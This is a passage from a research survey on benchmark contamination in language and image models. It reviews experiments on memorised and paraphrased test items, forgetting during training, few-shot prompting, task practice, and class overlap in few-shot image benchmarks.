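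The 8-billion-parameter models memorised test items from fewer copies than the small models did. With the same number of copies, memorisation on nearly all tasks was weaker after 500 billion tokens of training than after 100 billion. The number of copies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model and the corpus.

Memorising some items helped the models little with others from the same test. On items with a dose of 0, the contaminated models did no better than their twins, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande they did worse. Its items come in pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, and Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence of each pair. The models were less accurate on the partner of a planted sentence than on sentences unrelated to anything planted, as expected if they were recalling the planted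 sentence's answer. When the researchers planted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions but tested them as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the dose rose.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, give the clearest figures for how accuracy changes with model size and the number of times a test question appears in the training data. They planted questions from seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests in that data and held back 10,000 others for comparison. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained at the Chinchilla ratio and tested zero-shot.

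| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies inflated the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. In preliminary runs, a single copy often changed the score by one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

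### Forgetting

Developers now train most models on much more text than the Chinchilla amount, and the extra text can undo the inflation. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies of each test item inflated the score of a 124-million-parameter model by 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, they could no longer detect any inflation.

To test whether the model was forgetting, they put all the copies in one early stretch of training and followed the model afterwards. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount, even the questions with 144 copies had no advantage. This depended on the later text being new, because when they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before it was complete.

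Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a standard step in training that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update. What remains at step $t_2$ of an update made at step $t_1$ is the fraction

$$w_{t_1}^{t_2} = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}\left(1-\gamma_i\lambda\right)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate (the size of the update) at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, for instance, an update shrinks to 5% of its size in about 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues infer that by the end of training OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a rough guide, because an early item can also affect the model through the later updates that built on it.

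Researchers tested forgetting in OLMo-7B by adding four copies of four tests to its training data partway through training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that rise disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA stayed inflated by about 2 points. OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, which is also the ratio of their sizes. If that pattern holds, a large model's protection from contamination depends on its tokens per parameter, not on the total size of its corpus.

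On MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that extra training on fresh text diluted contamination, lowering the test loss of clean models and raising that of heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on the separate MATH training problems similarly lowered the test loss of models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for those with more. Yet on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were improving on new problems while losing the memorised solutions, so a test result that gets worse after sensible fine-tuning may indicate earlier contamination.

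The experiments disagree about when in training contamination does the most harm. In the 1-billion-parameter Hubble models, items planted only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, and items planted only in the last quarter were memorised better than items spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues found the most inflation for evenly spread items. Magar and Schwartz found the most exploitation when the contamination came in the first third, but their learning rate fell steadily, so late items barely changed the weights. Their corpus was also tiny, which left the model little time to forget early items. The Hubble and Bordt results are the better guide to a modern training run. They suggest that a test item that appears on many web pages remains a concern, because the model will keep training on it until the end.

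### Contamination in the last stage of training

Many developers finish pretraining on a smaller, more selective mix of data, which leaves the model little time to forget that data. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) contaminated this stage on purpose. Gaperon is a family of open French-English models with 1.5 billion to 24 billion parameters. The final mix for the Pepper version included the training sets of some benchmarks, and the mix for the Garlic version also included the test sets.

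Scores rose less than the amount of test data would suggest. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the overall level of Qwen-2-7B, a model of similar size, only once test data made up 16% of the training mix. At higher shares, the model was trained on the test sets several hundred times and still did not score perfectly. Godey and colleagues think that the rest of the mix kept the model from memorising everything. They had also shuffled the answer options, so there was no single fixed string to memorise.

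Recall did not account for all of the gain. On CareQA, a healthcare test kept out of the training mix, accuracy rose from 39.4% for Pepper to 56.3% for a Garlic model. Accuracy on other held-out tests changed much less. Training on large numbers of exam questions apparently improved accuracy on at least one new exam, which the sparser insertion of test items in Hubble did not.

Ordinary data selection can make test questions more common in the training data without anyone intending it. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 test questions and their solutions into nearly 100,000 web documents, then ranked them all with four programs that developers use to select high-quality text. The program used for OLMo-2's data ranked every inserted question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. A developer who kept only the top 5% would make such questions about 20 times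 as common in the training data.

They also looked for the effect of accidental contamination. HellaSwag takes some of its passages from video captions and others from the how-to site WikiHow. For 19% of the WikiHow items, OLMo-2's training data contained the end of the passage followed by the correct continuation, typically about 12 times. OLMo-2-1B scored 76.7% on these items and 72.4% on WikiHow items overall, a gap of 4.3 points. If the matched items were merely easier, other models should show a similar gap, but theirs ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points. This suggests that contamination inflated OLMo-2-1B's score by roughly 2 to 4 points on the matched items and by less than one point on HellaSwag as a whole. The true figure may be higher, because the other models could have trained on WikiHow too. Still, the work on forgetting would predict a small effect from a dozen copies in a training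 run of 4 trillion tokens.

### What the few examples do

The Hubble and Bordt results on planted items are almost all zero-shot, so they do not show what happens when the prompt contains solved examples. Examples from the same test might make the model more likely to reproduce what it has memorised. They might also help a model that never saw the test items more than a contaminated one, which already has the answers, and so reduce the amount by which contamination raises the score.

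Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found evidence for the first effect in GPT-4. They split items from public datasets in two, gave the model the first piece, and counted how often it produced the second exactly or almost exactly. In the version closest to ordinary few-shot prompting, GPT-4 completed between 11% and 16.5% of items, depending on the dataset, with no examples in the prompt. It completed between 18% and 63.5% with 25 or 50 other items from the same dataset in the prompt, and between 24% and 75% with 100 or 200. Most of the increase came from the texts of the examples, and little came from their labels.

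Some of this increase may not come from memory. The highest figure, 75%, came from WNLI, where the second sentence often repeats part of the first with a name in place of a pronoun. One item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and continues "Pete is very successful". A model that has read 25 such pairs could work out the continuation without having trained on it. A control with newly written items in the same style would show how often this happens.

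Golchin and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did better at the tasks on items it could reproduce, and that task performance and memorisation rose together when few-shot prompting beat zero-shot. But there is no matching version of GPT-4 trained without the test items to compare it with. The items it reproduced may have been easier, and the few-shot examples may have improved performance and recall separately.

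Godey and colleagues tested two versions of Gaperon, Garlic and the less contaminated Pepper, with and without examples in the prompt. The table shows how many points higher the 8-billion-parameter Garlic model scored than Pepper.

| Test | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| HellaSwag | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Belebele, French | 21.8 | 3.6 |
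| ARC-Challenge, French | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag, French | 4.0 | 3.3 |

On all seven tests, the difference between Pepper and Garlic was smaller with five examples than with none. On the French version of Belebele, a reading test, the examples raised Pepper's score from 49.1% to 73.9% and Garlic's only from 70.9% to 77.4%. Pepper probably learned from the prompt how to handle the question format, which Garlic had already seen in training. If so, the zero-shot difference partly reflects familiarity with the format, and the five-shot difference is a better measure of what Garlic gained from the items themselves. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the differences were too small and irregular to show a pattern.

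Wei and colleagues report five-shot scores for their pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, but the PIQA and WinoGrande items they planted came from those tests' training sets. The two models in each pair scored within a point of each other on both tests. This suggests that adding a small amount of other items from the same task does not inflate a few-shot score, but it does not show what adding the test items themselves would do.

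There is thus no good evidence that few-shot prompts raise inflation above the zero-shot level, and some evidence from one model family that they lower it. Examples may well bring out more memorised text, as they seemed to in GPT-4, and still reduce inflation if they help the clean model even more. A direct test could compare the twins in each Hubble pair on the same planted items, with and without examples in the prompt. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since used these pairs to test ways of correcting inflated scores.

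## Paraphrases and practice on the same task

Most of those experiments planted copies of test items in the corpus, so a search could have found them. A corpus can also contain a paraphrased test problem, or thousands of other problems of the same kind. Both can raise a few-shot score, but a search for copies will not find them.

### Rewording a test

Developers usually filter a corpus by looking for a run of words, often 13, that a training document shares with a test item. This method fails to match the two list-flattening programs described earlier, one in the test and one in Olmo 3's data, because they share only fragments of a few words. Yet a model that has learned either program can do the task.

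Searching for shorter runs of matching words catches more rewordings but also flags uncontaminated text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions with the same four options in the same order ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). A 10-word search matches them because of the options alone.

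Much of the concern about reworded tests goes back to a paper by Yang and colleagues. They had a strong language model rewrite each test item, and repeated the rewrite if a standard detector still flagged the result. They then fine-tuned small models on the rewritten tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the models with 13 billion parameters.

| Test | Model | Before | After training on the reworded test |
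|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | CodeLlama | 36.0 | 81.1 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, the models were given five solved examples in the prompt when tested before training, but none when tested after it. In trials on MMLU and HumanEval, a search for matching 10-word sequences found none of the reworded items. Training on translated items also raised scores, and Llama 2 reached 80.9% on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese version.

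These are worst cases. The models trained on the reworded tests themselves, for 16 passes in the case of MMLU, with no half of the test left out to show how much was recall and how much was skill. Rewordings also occur in ordinary training data. Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare each test item with the most similar training texts. They found rewordings of 18.9% of HumanEval's problems in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, and of 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a dataset written by an OpenAI model. Even the official training set of MATH contained rewordings of 79 of the 5,000 test problems. For example, one test problem is to find the number of three-digit multiples of 11, and a training problem is to find how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

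### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched much more text, all of it from Olmo 3's published data. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content got similar vectors. For each test problem, they selected candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the closest vectors. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the candidate would be enough to solve the test problem, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged.

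Every problem in MBPP, a test of entry-level Python tasks, had at least one such semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters removed few of the duplicate pairs. The best single method, the search for shared 50-character strings used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

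Spiesberger and colleagues regard their prevalence figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate in a check against human labels. But the figures could also be too high, because a test problem counts as duplicated if the judge flags even one of its many candidates. At one false alarm per 100 pairs, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 63% chance of being wrongly counted. Rare false alarms can't explain the MBPP result, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, since it falls to 28.4% when only the closest match counts.

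The pairs counted as duplicates also vary in how similar they are. Only a quarter of the CodeForces pairs were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language. In 63% of the pairs, the problems had different statements but the same underlying algorithm. One MBPP problem asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its listed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Solving the second would be good practice for the first. Another MBPP task asks for the even numbers in a list, an exercise that any corpus that teaches Python will contain.

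A plainer failure was that the reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles, along with their solutions. For puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. They found no copies in the data for the previous stage, when the score rose from 18% to 28.4%, so most of the total improvement had another source.

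### Training on half a test

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues divided three tests in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the seen items, and tested it on the original wording of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training items. Each test had a control, a different test from roughly the same field, to show whether any gain extended beyond that test.

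The third test was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. A program builds each mystery from a tree of facts, and a language model turns it into a story. A semantic duplicate of a MuSR item is a new story written from the same tree, sometimes with inessential branches changed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where there were several kinds of duplicate.

| Test | Before | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
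|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | 66.0 | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

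On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on mysteries it had trained on in some form, and just as much on mysteries it hadn't. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to the control. The results on the other two tests are less clear. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by almost 12 points, which looks like an ordinary improvement in Python.

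The equal gains on MuSR mean that recall contributed little to them. None of the training stories duplicated an unseen mystery, so the model must have learned something common to all the mysteries, perhaps how the stories distribute means, motive and opportunity among the suspects. It also learned from its teacher, since the gains were about five points smaller when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions. Training on the corpus texts most similar to MuSR barely changed the score, but none of those texts was a puzzle of this kind. The experiment lacks a run on brand-new mysteries with solutions by the same teacher. If that run had also gained 20 points, the cause would be practice with the format rather than duplication.

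A second experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a test item were duplicates of it, or about four per 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the run with 500 of those examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored higher on the unseen mysteries by 11.4 points (Olmo 3), 9.9 points (Qwen3) and 11.4 points (Qwen3.5).

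The Olmo 3 figure is shaky. After five passes there was no difference on the unseen items, and much of the later gap arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The duplicate rate is also questionable. Spiesberger and colleagues took it from MBPP, a test of very common programming tasks, although they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The rate looks high even for MBPP. Four duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each of 257 test problems would make duplicates about a tenth of all training examples, unless many examples duplicate several problems at once.

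All of these experiments fine-tuned models at the end of training, with many passes over the same items. Duplicates scattered through pretraining might have much less effect, given how quickly Bordt and colleagues' models forgot exact copies. The controls are also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so that score could have stayed flat even if the model had become better at solving mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles was a set of school science questions rather than other logic puzzles.

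### Datasets from before and after the crawl

If practice on a task raises the score, few-shot results should be worse on tasks that appeared after a model's developers collected its data. Li and Flanigan tested this on 16 classification datasets with 12 models released between 2020 and 2023. In 136 of the 192 pairings, the dataset came out before the model's data collection ended, and in the other 56 it came out after. For each pairing, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label.

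Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. Li and Flanigan then took the newer datasets and excluded every pairing of model and dataset in which the model could write an example of the task when asked. They treated this ability as a sign that the model had trained on such examples. In the remaining 51 pairings, only one model did significantly better than the baseline.

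The newer datasets might be harder. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan dropped tasks known to be difficult for language models, and they found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model ($R^2 = 0.001$). This is a good check on general difficulty, though a task can be easy to learn from thousands of labeled examples and still be hard to do from a prompt.

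The figure of one in 51 has other weaknesses. A capable model can write an example of a sentiment task because it understood the request, so the exclusion rule tends to remove the better models. The oldest models, such as the original GPT-3, also had the most newer datasets. The majority baseline is hard to beat when one label dominates. If 80% of the items are neutral, a model that correctly labels many of the others can still score below 80%. These models are far behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what few-shot prompting can achieve today.

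A dataset released after a model's training data were collected may still be contaminated. Later versions of GPT-3 did well on one such dataset, FOMC, a set of central bank statements. Its creators had tested it on GPT-3 models, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI trained later versions on the submitted data.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt treat practice on the task as legitimate, or at least impossible to prevent. Developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose their data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. Outsiders can't tell how much practice a model has had, so Dominguez-Olmedo et al. propose giving every model plenty of it before comparing scores.

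They applied this to 56 base models (models without later instruction training), which they tested on MMLU and GSM8K with five examples in the prompt. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation spent on pretraining, $c_e$ is the point on the log scale at which scores begin to rise above chance, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computation.

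The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks because the older models gained a great deal from the practice and the newer ones gained little.

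Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models were no better than chance. Afterwards, accuracy across all three families depended on the amount of computation and hardly at all on the family. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured as the improvement in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

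Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave task practice to only some of the older models, which created gaps of 9 and 22 points. Giving the practice to all of them removed the gaps. In the second, they changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and the school science test ARC. These tests are normally scored by the probability a model gives each possible answer, and newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models were ahead by 11 to 12 points. A model that had memorised the items would probably have had an advantage in the original format too, so the newer models' lead seems to reflect skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

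Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice on the same task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

However, the adjusted score is no longer a few-shot score, because a model that has just been trained on 600,000 mathematics problems is not learning the task from five examples. The adjustment predicts which model will be better after fine-tuning, which helps someone who plans to fine-tune. The unadjusted scores are more useful to someone who will only put five examples in a prompt, because the newer models' head start is a real advantage there.

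Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method and showed that models' rankings on related tests often disagree, and agree much better after the models have had the same practice. But the result depends on the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

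Their alternative needs one labelled example. The model first practises on that example by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. It then practises on the test questions without their answers. It answers each question 32 times, and answers that match the most common one earn the reward. The first step can be essential. Without it, one model on a clinical diagnosis test drifted into answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, since giving the same answer every time always earns the reward.

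After this practice, the correlation between models' rankings on GSM8K and on another mathematics test rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Specialised reasoning models had previously scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model they were built on. That lead almost disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, kept some of theirs. One small Llama base model's score on the MATH problems rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, so its original score was almost useless as a measure of its mathematical ability.

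The model practises on the test questions, so Wang and Heckel also trained it on half of them and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, which is consistent with Dubey's results for unlabelled test texts. The method doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers can differ, so a majority vote means little.

### Where contamination ends

Researchers differ on what counts as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues include paraphrased test items, but not an ability to do the task that the model learned from other, uncontaminated data. They grant that such an ability may undermine a "zero-shot" claim. Li and Flanigan count any training example of the task as contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the task is not malpractice but still distorts comparisons. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each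 suits a different use of the score.

The more modest claim is that a model will do about as well on new items from the same source. Practice on the same task doesn't undermine this claim. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 scored about 87% on MuSR mysteries it had never trained on, and it should score about the same on the next batch from the same generator. Paraphrases of test items undermine the claim only if the model does better on those items than on new ones. That advantage was only 1.5 points for reworded MBPP items, compared with 14 points for exact copies.

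Palavalli and colleagues found similarly small differences when they continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on exact and altered test items for summarisation and question answering. They trained other copies of the model on an equal number of fresh items from the same task, then fine-tuned every copy on the task's normal training set. The fresh items often helped as much as the test items did. Their definitions depend on the distinction between a paraphrase and an ordinary practice item, but it often made little difference to the score.

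The claim that a few labeled examples are enough should be held to Li and Flanigan's stricter standard, since earlier practice on the task undermines the claim even if every test item is new. Comparing a model's scores with and without examples in the prompt would show how much the examples add, though they may help only by conveying the answer format.

The most demanding claim is that the model has learned something new or can reason its way through unfamiliar problems. For this claim, even training on a different problem with the same algorithm matters. Yang and colleagues leave open whether one such case counts as contamination. A GSM8K test problem gives Emil's age and asks for the combined ages of his father and brother, and a training problem has the same structure with Diane, Alex and Allison and different numbers. This is useful practice for a model meant to solve school problems,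 since next year's problems will follow the same patterns. But if the score is cited as evidence of reasoning, the training problem should be removed, and a filter that matches 13-word sequences will not detect it.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that none of this matters in practice. Developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, and a model that has practised everything its users want is useful even if its generalisation is shallow. They accept this goal as legitimate, but ask developers who pursue it to say openly that they no longer keep training and test data separate.

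## Image classifiers that have already seen the "novel" classes

Few-shot image benchmarks require that test classes be absent from training, so they split a dataset by class. miniImageNet, one of the most widely used, takes 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. It assigns 64 classes to training (the base classes), 16 to validation and 20 to testing.

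The division only works if the model trains on nothing else. A model pretrained on all of ImageNet, even without labels, has already trained on the 20 test classes, including the test photographs.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, show how much such pretraining can raise a score. They took a network that had trained on ImageNet by a method called DINO, which uses no labels. DINO cuts a large crop and several small ones from the same picture and trains the network to give matching outputs for all of them. To classify, they averaged the network's outputs for the labelled pictures of each class,

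$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k} f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for picture $x$ and $S_k$ is the set of labelled pictures of class $k$. A new picture goes to the class with the nearest average. With one labelled picture for each of five classes, and no training on miniImageNet itself, this gave 88.8% accuracy. After practice episodes on the base classes it gave 93.1%.

The likely reason is that DINO had already put pictures of the same animal close together, so one labelled picture only has to name an existing group.

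### Self-supervision on the base classes alone

Self-supervised pretraining can exclude the test classes. Hiller, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, pretrained their networks to reconstruct hidden patches using only the base classes of each benchmark. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervision Can Be a Good Few-Shot Learner*, also used only the base classes, without their labels. They mention an earlier method that pretrained on unlabelled images of the test classes, which they call somewhat contrary to the motivation of few-shot learning.

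Lu and colleagues also explain why training without labels might suit new classes. Supervised pretraining maximises the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$, which measures how much information the network's representation $Z$ of an image contains about the image's label $Y$. Self-supervised pretraining maximises a lower bound on $I(Z;X)$, the information $Z$ contains about the image $X$ itself. A network trained only to tell 64 base classes apart can discard details that do not help with that task, including those that would distinguish a new class. Consistent with this, Hiller and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, their self-supervised networks beat supervised ones by more than 10 points on miniImageNet's test classes.

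The same argument explains why class overlap matters even when pretraining uses no labels. If the corpus contains the test classes, a representation that keeps as much information as possible about the corpus images will keep details that distinguish those classes.

The table compares the two approaches on five-way tests. Each uses a small vision transformer that had further training with the labels of the base classes.

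| Benchmark | Labelled pictures per class | Pretrained on base classes only (%) | Pretrained on all of ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 86.1 | 92.5 |

The 25-point gap on miniImageNet does not isolate the effect of class overlap, because ImageNet has over 30 times as many pictures as miniImageNet's base classes and the two research groups used different pretraining and classification methods. Neither paper includes the natural control, which is to pretrain on ImageNet without the 20 test classes. That would still leave about 98% of the pictures.

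The CIFAR-FS rows are a partial substitute, because this benchmark's pictures do not come from ImageNet, although some of its classes also occur there. The ImageNet model had the same advantage in amount of training data, yet it led by only 5 or 6 points. This smaller lead would be expected if much of the gap on miniImageNet came from training on the test classes and pictures. But CIFAR-FS pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may be less useful for them regardless of which classes it was trained on.

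### The case for allowing the overlap

Hu and colleagues anticipated the complaint. They agree that class overlap goes against the definition of few-shot learning used in meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it will learn the next one quickly. They also say that anyone comparing meta-learning algorithms should worry about the overlap. But they see the test as a measure of how well one can build a classifier from very few labels, and they think the overlap does no harm for that purpose.

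They also argue that overlap is almost unavoidable in practice. Some of the ten image collections in the Meta-Dataset benchmark, including those of birds, aircraft and everyday scenes, share classes with ImageNet, and researchers test on them anyway. Someone with a real task would use whatever pretrained network was available. Hu and colleagues therefore propose that researchers choose their pretraining data freely and report it clearly, and that a few-shot method be judged only by how much it improves on a simple baseline built on the same data.

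They offer some evidence that the shared photographs did not produce their scores. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, did about as well as DINO, although they say its web photographs do not have this overlap with the benchmark. With the same type of network and five labelled pictures per class, the two scored 92.2% and 92.0% on miniImageNet. This agrees with Dubey's finding that pretraining on the exact test texts gave no measurable advantage over other texts from the same task. The comparison provides little evidence about class overlap, because a large collection of web photographs will contain most of miniImageNet's classes, and the captions often name them.

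Labels made little difference. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet with its labels scored 99.4% on the same test, against 98.0% for DINO. For an older type of network, the scores were 97.4% with labels and 92.0% with DINO. Hu and colleagues welcome this result because it means practitioners can do without labelled data. But because most of the benefit of pretraining did not depend on labels, the absence of labels is weak evidence that the test classes were new to the model.

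### The objection from video

Zhu, Wang and colleagues had already argued the opposite in *Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (2021). They held that few-shot learning tests whether a network generalises to new classes, not just to new pictures of familiar ones. Almost all few-shot video methods at the time started from a network trained on ImageNet. The supposedly new actions in Kinetics, a set of video clips, included riding an elephant and playing drums, and ImageNet has classes for Indian elephants and drums. A network could therefore have trained on hundreds of pictures of the object that reveals the action.

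They tested this by changing the pretraining while keeping the classes fixed. The table shows their best method's accuracy on five-way tests with Kinetics.

| Pretraining | One labelled clip per class (%) | Five labelled clips per class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 56.9 |
| None, but nearly eight times as many base-class clips | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| ImageNet without labels | 65.8 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet with labels | 74.6 | 86.6 |

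Zhu and colleagues point to the last two rows. MoCo, the self-supervised method they used, can match or beat supervised pretraining on some other tasks. They therefore attribute its lower score here to the supervised network having learned more about the supposedly new classes from its labels. This is plausible, but MoCo may instead have learned poorer features for this task.

In the second row, extra clips from the base classes, which contain none of the test classes, produced about 60% of the gain from unlabelled ImageNet pictures. A good deal of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to come from having more data, which a researcher can get without breaking the rule.

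Results on a second dataset in the same paper, Something-Something V2, also fit the idea that overlap matters. Its classes are actions with unspecified objects, such as pushing something, so recognising an elephant or a drum doesn't identify the class. ImageNet pretraining with labels raised one-shot accuracy by 10 points on this dataset, compared with 28 on Kinetics. But the Something-Something networks were also trained on ten times as many clips, which left less for pretraining to add.

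### CLIP and its search for duplicates

CLIP's pretraining comes much closer to supplying the labels. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. It has one network for images and one for text, and training brings their outputs for a matching picture and text closer together. To classify a picture zero-shot, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a pangolin" and picks the closest. Any pangolin photographs in the training data with "pangolin" in their captions are, in effect, labelled examples for this task.

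Radford, Kim and colleagues checked for contamination when they introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They built a detector for near-duplicate images and ran it on 35 evaluation datasets, dividing each test set into images with a near-duplicate in the training data and a clean subset without any. They measured the effect of the overlap as the difference between zero-shot accuracy on the whole test set and on the clean subset. They also used a binomial test to check whether accuracy was significantly higher on the overlapping images than on the clean subset.

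The overlap had little effect on accuracy. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the detector found none in nine datasets. Overall accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and only two of those changes were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap at 21.5% but gained only 0.2 points. The developers found that many captions of the duplicated images did not mention the location, so these images were mostly input-only contamination.

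This is decent evidence about duplicates, with the usual caveat that overlapping images may be easier or harder than the others. It cannot measure class overlap, because the detector correctly doesn't flag a different photograph of the same bird species, even when the caption names the species.

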